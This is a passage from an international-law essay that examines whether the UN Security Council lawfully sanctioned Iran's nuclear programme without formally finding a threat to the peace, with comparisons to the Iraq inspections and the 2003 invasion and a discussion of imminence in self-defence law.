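Article 39 leaves it to the Council to determine whether a threat exists, and Reed argues that the Council found one by adopting resolution 1696. On this reading, the Council doesn't have to use particular words to make the determination. If it may use Articles 40 and 41 only after finding a threat, and it used them, it must have found one.

Bolton, the American ambassador, had argued along these lines a week before the vote. Spies and Burroughs quote him telling reporters that the Council did not need an "abracadabra" to make a resolution binding, and that there were many ways to show its intention. Bolton was right that a resolution can bind without a set formula, as the International Court of Justice held in the Namibia opinion. But an intention to bind Iran, however clear, does not show that the Council had found a threat.

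The Charter does not prescribe a form for determinations, which supports Reed's argument. It also seems unlikely that fourteen governments thought they were acting outside the Charter. But the drafting history is a serious problem for the argument. Lawyers usually imply a term because the parties took it for granted, and here the negotiators removed it from the draft.

The Council's members may have agreed on the legal consequence and disagreed only about stating the reason. If so, the resolutions are weak evidence of what "threat to the peace" means. If some members thought Iran's programme was a threat and others merely tolerated the use of Chapter VII, they had no common view of how close to a weapon a state must be to threaten the peace.

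### Does Article 40 need a finding first?

Another defence of resolution 1696 relies on Article 40, which lets the Council call for provisional measures to prevent a situation from getting worse, "before making the recommendations or deciding upon the measures provided for in Article 39". If the Council can call for these measures before deciding what to do under Article 39, perhaps it can also do so before finding a threat. The Council echoed Article 40 when it wrote of preventing "an aggravation of the situation", and Churkin described the suspension as an interim measure while the issue was being resolved.

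Spies and Burroughs call this a departure from the orthodox reading, on which Article 40 applies only once the Council has found a threat. The text allows either reading, because it puts provisional measures before recommendations and sanctions without specifying whether they may also come before the determination. Earlier practice favours the orthodox reading. In resolution 598 (1987), on the Iran-Iraq war, the Council determined that there was a breach of the peace before acting under Articles 39 and 40.

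Letting provisional measures come first also makes practical sense, because they are meant to hold a situation still while the Council finds out more. Requiring the Council to reach its conclusion beforehand would defeat that purpose. Under Article 40, such measures do not prejudice the rights or claims of the parties, so an order to pause enrichment would not settle whether Iran had a right to enrich.

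Resolution 1696 may not need Article 40. Spies and Burroughs acknowledge an argument that the Council can issue binding decisions under Article 25 whether or not it finds a threat. China's delegate, Liu Zhenmin, relied on Article 25 when he told Iran that all members had to carry out the Council's resolutions. A demand to suspend enrichment, with no penalty attached, would fit Pobjie's category of binding orders that are not coercive.

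Neither Article 40 nor Pobjie's argument justifies the sanctions in resolution 1737 and its successors, because Article 40 covers only provisional measures and Pobjie's argument does not extend to coercive measures. The last sentence of Article 40 requires the Council to "duly take account" of a failure to comply with provisional measures. Iran had plainly failed to comply, but the Council could take account of that without finding that it threatened the peace.

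### Did the sanctions have a legal basis?

Spies (2007), in *The Security Council and Iran*, argues that the Council adopted sanctions without the finding that the Charter requires. Article 41 allows measures "to give effect to its decisions", words the Council repeated in the preambles to resolutions 1737 and 1747, but Spies maintains that the Council can use Article 41 only after making a finding under Article 39. On this view, the power to give binding orders does not by itself include the power to enforce them.

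Spies's argument is more convincing. If the Council could use Article 41 without a finding under Article 39, it could give an order under Article 25 about a minor danger, wait for the state to refuse, and then impose sanctions for the refusal. Article 39 would no longer restrict anything. The Council came close to that sequence with Iran. Reed accepts that the IAEA had no legal right to make Iran suspend enrichment, so Iran's duty to suspend came from resolution 1696 alone. The Council then cited Iran's breach of that duty as a reason for sanctions.

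Spies offers several explanations for the Council's actions, which can all be true at once. The Council may have been adapting its role to dangers the Charter's drafters did not foresee, by enforcing rules against the spread of nuclear weapons that have no strong enforcement of their own. It may have been trying to keep the United States inside a collective process while denying it an excuse for war. The permanent members may also have used sanctions to settle a political dispute to which several of them were parties, although Chapter VI allows only recommendations for settling such disputes.

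At the UN Security Council's *5647th meeting* (2007), South Africa raised the lack of a finding that Iran's programme was a threat. Dumisani Kumalo, who was presiding over the Council that March, said that it had to keep to its task of dealing with threats to peace. If the sponsors believed that the programme was such a threat, he said, they should have asked the Council to decide on a draft about that, instead of acting "as if the Iranian Government itself posed a threat".

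Spies reads this as a complaint about the lack of a determination, but Kumalo was at least as concerned about the scope of the sanctions. Resolution 1747 banned all Iranian arms exports and imposed sanctions on senior commanders of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Spies sees no obvious connection between these measures and the nuclear programme. A finding limited to the programme would have made them harder to justify. The 1977 finding about South Africa's arms purchases was similarly narrow, and it justified little beyond an arms embargo.

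Kumalo then voted for the resolution, as did every other member. The unanimous vote makes it harder to call the sanctions void, although it does not cure a legal defect, since fifteen governments cannot give themselves a power that the Charter withholds. In the Namibia opinion, the International Court of Justice presumed that a resolution is valid if the Council passes it according to its own procedure, and it accepted that consistent practice can affect how states read the Charter's voting rules. Practice could also affect what form a determination must take. The safest conclusion is that the sanctions were binding in practice, but are lawful in theory only if the resolution implies a finding that the members had avoided making.

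### Iran's defence and the replies

Iran's ambassador, Javad Zarif, asked to speak before the vote on resolution 1696, but the Council let him speak only afterwards. He said that a peaceful programme posed no threat to international peace and security, so the Council's involvement was "void of any legal basis or practical utility". In March 2007, Foreign Minister Manouchehr Mottaki repeated that the programme "presents no threat" and fell outside the Council's mandate.

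Zarif supported this with evidence of intent. He said that Iran's leader had issued a religious decree against nuclear weapons and that such weapons had no place in the country's military doctrine. He also challenged the Council's record of identifying threats. In 1951, Britain had submitted a draft that treated the nationalisation of Iran's oil industry as a threat to international peace and security, but the same permanent members had not spoken of such a threat when Iraq invaded Iran in 1980. This showed that the permanent members applied the phrase selectively, but not that they were wrong about the nuclear programme.

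The other governments did not all answer the claim that there was no threat:

| Government | Main argument in July 2006 |
|---|---|
| United States | Iran was pursuing nuclear weapons, and that pursuit was a direct threat to peace |
| Britain | Iran's history of concealment raised questions, and enrichment would teach it how to make material for a bomb |
| Russia | The IAEA needed support to resolve its questions and restore trust |
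| China | The Council should protect the non-proliferation system and the IAEA's authority, and return to talks |
| Qatar | The Council should wait a few days for Iran's reply while the region was "inflamed" |

Bolton alone in this group defended the resolution by saying that a threat existed. He had made the same argument about North Korea's missiles two weeks earlier, and the Council had not adopted a finding of a threat in that case either. His argument about Iran also assumed that it wanted nuclear weapons, which Iran denied.

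Without relying on that assumption, the British ambassador, Emyr Jones Parry, argued that continued enrichment, even as research, would give Iran the know-how to produce material for weapons. This argument is about capability, so it would hold whatever Iran intended at the time. But it would apply equally to any other country learning to enrich uranium, so Britain needed the history of concealment to explain why Iran was different.

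Qatar cast the only vote against, though it was less than 200 kilometres from the reactors concerned and had more to fear from an accident or a war than most members. Its ambassador, Nassir Al-Nasser, wanted time to find out Iran's "real intentions", though he did not argue that the programme was harmless. He noted that the Council had waited longer on more urgent questions. Iran had set itself a deadline of 22 August to reply, nine days before the Council's deadline, so waiting until then would have done little harm.

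Spies and Burroughs go further and see no basis for finding a threat. They cite estimates from the IAEA, independent experts and the head of American intelligence that Iran was several years from being able to make enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon. It was probably at least a decade from a deliverable arsenal. This timeline is strong evidence against any claim that an attack was near, but weaker evidence against a finding that present facts had created a danger, because a state that needs several years to build a bomb may be easiest to stop early.

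### How the burden of proof moved to Iran

Evatt told the Council in 1946 that finding a threat was "a question of proving things", and Poland lost partly because it could not prove its case against Spain. In Iran's case, the Council did not claim to have proof of a weapons programme. It counted the IAEA's unanswered questions against Iran, along with Iran's past failures to report and its refusal to take steps "essential to build confidence" in the programme's "exclusively peaceful purpose".

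The conditions for lifting the sanctions worked the same way. Under resolution 1747, the Council would suspend the measures while Iran suspended enrichment. It would end them only after determining that Iran had fully complied and had met the requirements of the IAEA's board. Spies points out that any permanent member could block that decision, so Iran in effect had to satisfy the United States. Under the six powers' offer, annexed to the resolution, the enrichment suspension could be reviewed only after confirmation that there were "no undeclared nuclear activities or materials in Iran".

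It is very hard to prove that a large country has no undeclared nuclear material. Zarif told the Council that Iran had accepted more than 2,000 inspector-days in three years, handed over more than 1,000 pages of declarations and opened military sites. He also said that the IAEA had put 45 other countries, 14 of them European, in the same category as Iran because it had not yet concluded that they had no undeclared material. Spies and Burroughs give Canada, the Czech Republic and South Africa as examples. They add that Brazil had not signed an Additional Protocol and had just opened a commercial enrichment plant.

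The comparison is only partly fair. The IAEA had said that it would take longer to reach a conclusion about Iran because Iran had concealed activities in the past. Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2006, so inspectors lost the access they needed to reach that conclusion. It is reasonable to ask more of a government that has hidden things before and controls the remaining evidence.

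Iran also had to prove more than its treaty duties required. The basic task of IAEA inspections is to verify that a state has not diverted the nuclear material it has declared, and Kumalo noted that the agency had been able to verify this in Iran. The legal scholar Daniel Joyner argues in *Iran's Nuclear Program and International Law* (2016) that this was the correct legal standard and that the IAEA exceeded its authority by asking for more. The agency itself had stressed in 2006 that safeguards obligations and confidence-building measures were "different, distinct and not interchangeable".

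A treaty standard does not limit the Security Council, however, because its decisions take priority over other treaties under Article 103. The Council could therefore require more of Iran than the NPT did. Whether it should have done so without first finding a threat is the question raised earlier. The less evidence the Council requires before acting, the more important it is that it state what danger it believes exists.

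The Council could justifiably demand a pause in enrichment on less evidence than an irreversible step would need, because a government with a truly civilian programme could resume work later, having lost only time and money. But this argument weakens as the pause lengthens and sanctions accumulate. By March 2007, Jones Parry was saying that cooperation required the removal of "any doubt" that Iran could develop nuclear weapons. No country with enrichment technology could meet that standard if it were taken literally.

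Later findings partly supported the suspicion, but not Bolton's claim. In December 2015, the IAEA assessed that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003. It found no credible signs of such work after 2009. The Council was therefore right in 2006 to think that Iran had not disclosed everything. The Council's resolutions did not depend on Iran still trying to build a bomb, which is one practical advantage of saying "proliferation risks" instead of "threat".

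### How snapback works

In July 2015, Iran reached an agreement with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. Iran would limit enrichment and accept closer inspection, and the others would lift sanctions. The Council endorsed the deal unanimously in resolution 2231. Its earlier Iran resolutions ended in January 2016, after the IAEA had confirmed Iran's first steps, but the Council kept a procedure for bringing them back:

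1. A state that participates in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant.
2. Any Council member may submit a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must submit one.
3. The Council votes within 30 days of the notification.
4. If the draft fails, the earlier resolutions apply again after the thirtieth day.

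This reverses the usual effect of the veto. The Council votes on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so a permanent member can use its veto to bring them back. The United States insisted on this because it feared that Russia or China would block new sanctions if Iran broke the deal.

The Council first adopted the sanctions without determining that the programme was a threat to the peace, and the procedure also allows them to return without that determination. The notifying state has to allege that Iran has not kept its promises, but no one has to show that the programme endangers peace.

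The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected that the United States was no longer a participant, and the Council's president took no action.

### The return of the sanctions in 2025

Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August 2025. By then Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, far above the deal's limit of 3.67% and fairly close to the level used in weapons. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June, and inspectors had lost most of their access. The three governments called the programme a clear threat to international peace and security, a description the Council had avoided in all five of its sanctions and enrichment resolutions.

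South Korea, which held the presidency, submitted the draft to keep the sanctions lifted. On 19 September, China, Russia, Algeria and Pakistan voted for it, nine members voted against and two abstained. The draft fell five votes short, so no permanent member had to use its veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deadline by six months failed by the same margin. The earlier resolutions took effect again at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September, three weeks before resolution 2231 was due to end.

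Iran, Russia and China reject this outcome, and in October 2025 they declared that resolution 2231 had expired on schedule, along with all its restrictions. They argue that the European governments did not complete the deal's procedure for settling disputes and had lost the right to use snapback by failing to deliver the economic benefits they had promised.

The Europeans reply that they never left the deal and that they started its dispute procedure in January 2020, after Iran began exceeding the deal's limits. This makes their case stronger than the American one in 2020. The wording of resolution 2231 also helps them, since a participant only has to state what it "believes" to be significant non-performance. Their case is weaker on the dispute procedure, which had run for more than five years without a clear conclusion. Lawyers can disagree about whether the Europeans had used it properly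 or merely started it.

The disagreement has practical effects because the Council relies on governments to enforce its sanctions. Governments that accept snapback have to apply the asset freezes and trade bans again, while Russia and China deny that any such duty exists. The restored resolutions have no expiry date. Ending them in a way that both groups accept would take a new resolution, which would be subject to the ordinary veto.

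## What happens when the Council's forecast is wrong?

When the Security Council judges a hidden weapons programme, it can miss a real threat or act on a false alarm, and Iraq provides an example of each. Before 1991, inspectors visited the country regularly and missed a large secret nuclear programme. In November 2002, the Council recognised a threat from Iraq's weapons, but investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion in March 2003. The Council did not order that invasion, however, and part of what it had said about Iraq was true.

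### The programme that inspectors missed

When the Council condemned the bombing of Osirak in 1981, it relied on IAEA safeguards in Iraq, but inspectors checked only what Iraq declared. At Tuwaitha, the main nuclear research centre, the declared areas covered little more than a quarter of the site, according to the IAEA. *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004) recounts that Iraq did much of its secret work in other buildings there, undetected for a decade. In November 1991, the British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that the agency's reports had indicated no significant diversion of nuclear material, although Iraq had been evading the safeguards (Hansard, 1991).

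The warning signs had included press reports of nuclear smuggling. Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* blames complacency, which it attributes to the fact that no state had yet committed a major deliberate violation. It adds that the rules barred inspectors from using such reports. Some governments also knew more than they shared. Kelley (2023) writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the United States knew a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim was producing uranium concentrate, while the IAEA did not.

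The failure to detect Iraq's nuclear programme does not justify a looser reading of Article 39. The buildings, machines and staff already existed, so the Council would have had plenty of present facts if anyone had reported them. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash effort to make a bomb from enriched uranium that was under IAEA safeguards.

### Disarmament under resolution 687

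The Security Council set out Iraq's disarmament duties in *Resolution 687 (1991)* after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait. It adopted the resolution under Chapter VII on 3 April, with Cuba voting against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. Iraq had already broken the peace, attacked other countries with missiles and used chemical weapons, so the Council did not have to rely on a forecast alone.

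Iraq had to do the following:

- declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles within 15 days;
- let inspectors remove or destroy all chemical and biological weapons, and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres;
- give up all material usable in nuclear weapons and the facilities for making it;
- accept long-term monitoring to show that it was not starting again.

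A new body, UNSCOM, inspected Iraq's weapons programmes except the nuclear one, which the IAEA handled. Under paragraph 22, the ban on Iraqi exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. Any permanent member could therefore keep the ban in place by refusing to agree.

The Council expected all this to take months. But Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and, Kelley reports, covered only what the IAEA already knew. Inspectors uncovered most of the rest themselves. By early 1994, they had removed all the weapons-usable nuclear material. When they left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, the IAEA was confident that it had missed no significant part of the nuclear programme, but UNSCOM still had open questions about chemical and biological weapons.

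### What did the Council decide in 2002?

On 8 November 2002, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441, which the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) reproduces. In the preamble, the Council recognised "the threat" that Iraq's non-compliance with Council resolutions and its "proliferation of weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles" posed to international peace and security. This wording is closer to a determination than the "proliferation risks" the Council later cited against Iran, although it wrote "recognizing" instead of "determining".

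The Council decided that Iraq was in "material breach" of its duties and gave it a "final opportunity" to comply. It gave inspectors the right to go anywhere without notice and required a full declaration from Iraq within 30 days. It also decided to meet at once if it heard of further violations, and recalled its warnings of "serious consequences". It did not find that Iraq had stockpiles, and it did not expressly authorise force.

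In resolution 678 of 1990, the Council allowed states to use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait and restore peace in the area. In 1991 it made the ceasefire depend on Iraq's acceptance of disarmament. The American and British governments argued that Iraq's material breach revived the 1990 authorisation. Resolution 1441 gives this argument some support, because its preamble recalls both the authorisation and the ceasefire condition.

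The argument is still the weaker one, because at the end of resolution 687 the Council reserved the right to take "such further steps as may be required" to carry it out. The sponsors of resolution 1441 also told other members that it contained no "automaticity", meaning no automatic resort to force. Britain's ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, said that a further breach would return to the Council "for discussion". He did not promise a new decision, and the American ambassador, Negroponte, said that nothing in the text prevented a state from defending itself or enforcing earlier resolutions. Mexico's ambassador said at the same meeting that force required the Council's prior and explicit authorisation.

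The sponsors later circulated another draft, printed by CBS News, under which the Council would have noted that Iraq's declaration contained false statements and omissions, but they never brought it to a vote. The invading states, not the Council, therefore made the claims that Iraq still had stockpiles and that the Council had already authorised an invasion.

### What did the inspectors and the survey find?

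UNMOVIC, which had replaced UNSCOM and was led by Hans Blix, resumed inspections on 27 November 2002. By 14 February 2003 it had carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites. In *Briefing of the Security Council*, Blix (2003) reported that inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction apart from a small number of empty chemical munitions. But an Iraqi document suggested that some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were "unaccounted for", and Blix told the Council neither to assume that the agent existed nor to rule it out.

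In January 2003, the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked for a few more months of inspections, calling them "a valuable investment in peace" (IAEA, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*). On 7 March, Blix said the remaining work would take months (Blix, *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, 2003). The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began the next day.

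The Iraq Survey Group, which the American government set up to look for the weapons, worked from May 2003 to September 2004. Its key findings appear in *Regime Strategic Intent* and the chapters that follow it.

| Suspected item | Inspectors, by 7 March 2003 | Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | No evidence of revival after 218 inspections at 141 sites | Ended in 1991, with no concerted effort to restart it |
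| Chemical weapons | Large quantities unaccounted for | Undeclared stockpile destroyed in 1991; a few old munitions left |
| Biological weapons | No mobile or underground factories found | Weapons apparently destroyed in 1991–92; programme abandoned around 1995–96 |
| Missiles | Al Samoud 2 exceeded the permitted range; 34 destroyed | No old Scud-type missiles kept; designs for ranges up to 1,000 kilometres |

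The missiles were a violation, so the Council was right about Iraq's non-compliance and partly right about its missiles. It was wrong if it meant that Iraq still had an active programme to make weapons of mass destruction. The Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild some of these weapons once sanctions ended, but it found no formal plan to do so.

American forces recovered thousands of old chemical weapons in Iraq between 2004 and 2009, according to an international watchdog's summary quoted in OODA Loop's *Thousands of Iraq Chemical Weapons Destroyed in Open Air, Watchdog Says* (2014). It is therefore inaccurate to say that Iraq had no chemical weapons, and those recovered were dangerous to anyone who handled them. But they were remnants of the earlier programme, and their discovery did not show that Iraq had resumed production.

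### Why could Iraq not prove that the weapons were gone?

In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed much of the weaponry it had failed to declare. Doing so also removed the best evidence that the weapons were gone. Blix told the Council that if the missing items did not exist, Iraq should present credible evidence of that, and that finding it was not the inspectors' task.

Some gaps were probably impossible to close. Iraq offered to measure how much anthrax and nerve-agent ingredient it had poured into the ground, but UNMOVIC's experts doubted that anyone could do so years later. Iraq also supplied the names of 83 people who had taken part in destroying chemical items. Blix welcomed the list, but said in March that if Iraq had such detailed information about the people, it must also have records of the quantities destroyed.

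The Iraq Survey Group had advantages that inspectors had lacked, including captured documents and former officials in custody. Yet one of its annexes reports inconsistent accounts of what had happened to 550 shells filled with mustard agent. If an occupying army could not account for the shells, Iraq's failure to do so was weak evidence that it was hiding them.

The inspectors nevertheless had good reasons for distrust. Iraq gave UNSCOM a document to support its claim that 15 missile warheads had arrived at a site called Nibai on 8 July 1991 and that it had destroyed them there the next day. An aerial photograph from 9 July showed no warheads and no sign of destruction. According to the Survey Group, Iraqi officials also kept knowingly giving the UN false information about biological agents until the invasion.

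Governments read such lies as evidence of hidden weapons, but an official may also lie to cover up an old programme, an earlier lie or an embarrassing lack of records. The Council would have needed some reason to think that a government without a stockpile would have behaved differently before it could infer one from the lies.

Kelley says that Iraq worked hard in 2002 and 2003 to prove it had no nuclear programme. He rejects as a mischaracterisation the popular explanation that Saddam kept the world unsure about Iraq's weapons to deter his enemies. His account is convincing for the nuclear inspections in which he specialised, but less so for the other weapons, since Blix described Iraq's cooperation before the end of January as "somewhat reluctant".

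### How often would a warning be right?

A fairly reliable warning can still usually be wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 suspected states have a secret weapons programme. If intelligence agencies flag 90% of those 20 and, by mistake, 5% of the other 980, they will flag 18 states that have a programme and 49 that don't.

| | Secret programme | No programme | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
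| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 67 flagged states, only 18, or about 27%, are guilty. The agencies catch nearly all the real programmes, but there are so many innocent states that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct warnings. If the Council imposed sanctions on every flagged state, it would punish 49 innocent ones.

Inspections can improve these odds. Suppose inspectors visit all 67 flagged states, find a programme in 15 of the 18 guilty ones and wrongly report a programme in 2 of the 49 innocent ones. Then 15 of the 17 states that fail the inspection are guilty (about 88%), compared with 3 of the 50 that pass (6%). So a weak signal can justify sending inspectors even when it is a poor reason for sanctions or force.

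The improvement depends on the inspectors not repeating the agencies' mistakes. Before 1991, regular visits to declared buildings would have added little, because Iraq did its secret work elsewhere. In 2002, Kelley says, new American analysts often recycled intelligence from the 1980s, so several reports that agreed could share one outdated source.

Iraq was also far more suspect than the average state in the example. If half of all suspected states had programmes, the same kind of warning would be right about 95% of the time. Of the flagged states that then passed one inspection with the same error rates, about 76% would still have programmes. Governments that remembered 1991 could therefore reasonably doubt the first clean reports.

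They had less excuse for how they treated the individual clues. Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes that American officials thought were for enriching uranium, but the IAEA concluded that they were probably for rockets. It also found that documents about a uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic. The Survey Group later examined 11 major depots that analysts had linked to chemical weapons and found plausible innocent explanations for the activity there. Blix had warned in February that the movement of munitions at a depot "could just as easily have been a routine activity".

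By March 2003, inspectors were answering these questions one by one, and another few months of inspections would have done much less harm than a war. The Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. was 'almost all wrong' on Iraq threat, report says* reports that the war had killed more than 1,000 Americans by October 2004. It had killed far more Iraqis.

### Sanctions and the cost of a missed weapon

The Council had banned nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990. Resolution 687 exempted medicine and food, but the ban on Iraqi exports left the country with little money to buy them. The Survey Group describes an economy in "terminal decline" until late 1996, when Iraq began selling oil under the UN-supervised Oil-for-Food programme. Researchers still disagree about how many people died because of the sanctions. Saddam's government raised about $11 billion outside the permitted channels, so the hardship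 fell mainly on people who had no say over the weapons.

Failing to detect an Iraqi weapon could also have been catastrophic. Shortly before the 1991 war, Saddam authorised biological attacks on Israel, Saudi Arabia and American forces if the need arose, and every Israeli city was a target. Iraq expected its secret enrichment programme to produce large amounts of bomb material by the mid-1990s. That danger made severe economic pressure easier to justify in 1991.

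The pressure seems to have worked, at least for a time. According to the Survey Group, Iraq ended its biological programme and chose not to resume making chemical weapons largely because Saddam wanted sanctions lifted. The lack of stockpiles in 2003 therefore does not show that the alarm in 1991 was false. British Prime Minister Tony Blair drew a different lesson from the same findings, saying that "sanctions were not working" (Salon, 2004). He was partly right about the later years, when smuggling and private deals were steadily weakening the sanctions.

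But the case for the broad trade restrictions weakened as inspectors destroyed more weapons. By 1998, the main remaining doubts were about old chemical and biological stocks and incomplete records, and banning ordinary exports could not recover lost documents. Saddam's wish to rearm was a better argument for an arms embargo and permanent monitoring, both of which the Council had already ordered in resolution 687.

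Monitoring alone might not have been enough, since Blix thought "strong outside pressure" was probably why inspectors had such good access in 2003. The Council could have kept up some pressure by suspending the trade restrictions and threatening to restore them, as it later did with Iran. That would have risked missing a weapon, but it would have harmed Iraqi civilians much less.

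## Must the danger be concrete and imminent?

The Charter does not require an attack to be imminent before the Council can find a threat to the peace. The imminence requirement comes from the law of self-defence, where it restrains a state acting on its own judgement. Under the concrete-danger reading, the Council would have to identify and prove a danger, and the harm would also have to be imminent. The arguments for requiring the Council to identify and prove a danger are much better than those for requiring imminence.

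### The case for a strict test

Enforcement under Chapter VII is an exception to two basic rules, the ban on force and the ban on UN intervention in a state's domestic affairs. Almost every government does something that a neighbour could call dangerous in the long run, such as enlarging its army or building a reactor. If such remote dangers were enough for a determination under Article 39, the Council could use its Chapter VII powers against almost any state.

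A strict standard also lets governments know in advance what will bring sanctions. In October 2006, the Council warned North Korea three days before its nuclear test that a test would be a clear threat. But when the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium because of "proliferation risks", other countries with enrichment plants could not tell whether the phrase covered them too.

Evidence of a planned attack tends to improve as the attack approaches, because troops move and crews load ships. When the attack is further off, the case that a threat exists depends more on what a government intends, which outsiders have to guess.

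The last argument for a strict test is that a looser one would give the permanent members more power over other states. Because they can veto any finding against themselves or their allies, a looser test would leave their own weapons programmes untouched. A strict test does not remove this imbalance, but it gives them fewer opportunities to exploit it.

These are good arguments for requiring a concrete danger, but few of them show that it must also be imminent. Whether states have notice of what is forbidden depends on how precisely the Council describes the conduct, and a limit on enrichment would be clear even if a bomb were ten years away. Imminence is also only a rough sign that the evidence is good, and the Council can ask for the evidence itself.

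Supporters of imminence can also argue that a government that has not yet decided to attack may still change its mind, and that early sanctions may harden its position. That may justify waiting in some cases, but requiring imminence in every case would be a poor rule because, as Lange argued over Spain, most of the sanctions in Article 41 would then come too late.

### Where imminence comes from

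In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada were holding an island in the Niagara River, and an American steamer, the *Caroline*, was bringing them supplies. British forces crossed the river at night, seized the ship on the American side, set it on fire and let it drift towards the falls. At least one American died. Britain said it had acted in self-defence.

Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, replied in 1841 that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that it had used no more force than that need required. Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted this standard in 1842 but maintained that Britain had met it. Lawyers still use the *Caroline* formula, and the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *America’s Airstrikes on Iran* applies it to the 2025 bombing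 of Iranian nuclear sites.

Article 51 of the Charter preserves an "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. It does not mention imminence. The International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* quotes the American lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell, who takes the wording literally and concludes that a state may not strike first to forestall an attack. Other lawyers think the word "inherent" preserves the older customary right, including the right to use force against an imminent attack.

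The International Court of Justice has not settled this. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the Court said it was expressing no view on imminent attacks because the issue had not come up. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* nevertheless cites the judgment as support for the strict reading.

Lawyers use three terms, inconsistently, for self-defence before an attack has occurred. "Anticipatory" self-defence is usually the general term, though some writers reserve it for imminent attacks. In the UN reports discussed below, self-defence is "pre-emptive" when the attack is imminent and "preventive" when it is more distant. The American government's 2002 security strategy blurred this distinction by using "preemptive" for action against attacks whose time and place were still uncertain.

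| Kind of self-defence | What the state is responding to | Example: an island facing invasion | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | An attack under way | Troops are landing | Lawful |
| Pre-emptive | An imminent attack | Loaded ships have orders to sail | Disputed, but widely accepted |
| Preventive | An attack that may come later | The landing ships are half built | Mostly rejected |

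According to Middle East Eye, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic sets out the same three positions and says that most international lawyers consider preventive self-defence "legally untenable".

### Why the Council is in a different position

A state that strikes first on its own authority decides for itself whether the danger is real. If it is wrong, it has already started a war by the time anyone finds out. The imminence requirement limits this risk by allowing such a strike only when there is no time to consult anyone else.

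When there is time, a state is supposed to turn to the Security Council and let it take over, since the right of self-defence under Article 51 lasts only until the Council has acted. The imminence requirement for self-defence exists because a state sometimes cannot wait for the Council, so it would be odd to apply that requirement to the Council itself.

Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed the High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, a group of sixteen experts, in 2003, after the invasion of Iraq had split the UN. The Panel developed this argument in its December 2004 report, *A More Secure World*. It accepted that a state may respond to an imminent attack, but it rejected preventive self-defence. In its view, a government with good arguments and evidence for preventive force should take them to the Council. If the Council refuses, it reasoned, there is by definition still time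 for persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment. The Panel thought unilateral prevention too dangerous for the world order because allowing one state to act this way "is to allow all."

The Panel did not apply these limits to the Council. It wrote that Chapter VII lets the Council approve any coercive action, including force, whether the threat is present, imminent or in the "more distant future". It said that a combination of terrorists, weapons of mass destruction and irresponsible states, for example, might justify force "before a latent threat becomes imminent".

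A latent threat already exists, even if it is not close to causing harm, so the Council can act on it without stretching Article 39. A threat that will arise only in the more distant future is harder to fit with the article's word "existence", which the Panel did not discuss. The Panel also included cases that were "simply a challenge to the Council's authority". This goes too far, because the Council could then create its own grounds for sanctions, as it nearly did with Iran.

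The argument also assumes that fifteen governments will judge better than one. Often they will, because the accuser has to persuade others and its target can reply. But many members have little intelligence of their own and rely on what a few large states tell them, so all fifteen votes may rest on the same mistake. The Council's unanimous vote on Iraq in November 2002 shows that agreement among members can give little protection against error. The Council did better the following March, when the United States and Britain failed to win enough support for a further resolution, but the two states invaded without one.

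### Five tests for using force

The Panel proposed five questions for the Council to consider before authorising force.

| Test | What the Council should ask |
|---|---|
| Seriousness of threat | Is the threatened harm clear and serious enough to justify force on its face? |
| Proper purpose | Is the main aim to stop or avert that threat? |
| Last resort | Are there reasonable grounds for thinking that other measures will fail? |
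| Proportional means | Is the action the minimum needed in scale, duration and intensity? |
| Balance of consequences | Could it succeed, and would acting probably be no worse than doing nothing? |

Only the first test concerns the danger itself, and it covers how clear and serious the danger is, not how soon it will cause harm. The Panel included timing only for threats inside a country, such as genocide, where it wanted the killing to be "actual or imminently apprehended".

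The tests are about when force is legitimate, and they don't cover sanctions. The Panel thought the Council already had the legal power to authorize force, so failing a test would make a resolution unwise but not unlawful. The tests would still have been useful in March 2003, when invading Iraq probably failed the third test, that force be a last resort, because inspectors had good access and were asking for a few more months.

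Annan endorsed most of this in his March 2005 report, *In Larger Freedom*. He wrote that Article 51 fully covers imminent threats. He added that where threats are "not imminent but latent", the Charter gives the Council full authority to use force, "including preventively". He asked the Council to adopt a resolution setting out principles close to the Panel's five. His version of the fifth mentioned only a reasonable chance of success and left out the comparison with doing nothing, which is often the hardest part of the decision.

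Annan overstated how settled his division of labour was. Some lawyers, such as O'Connell, do not accept that Article 51 covers imminent attacks. Neither Annan nor the Panel, whose members served as individuals, could bind governments.

### What governments adopted in 2005

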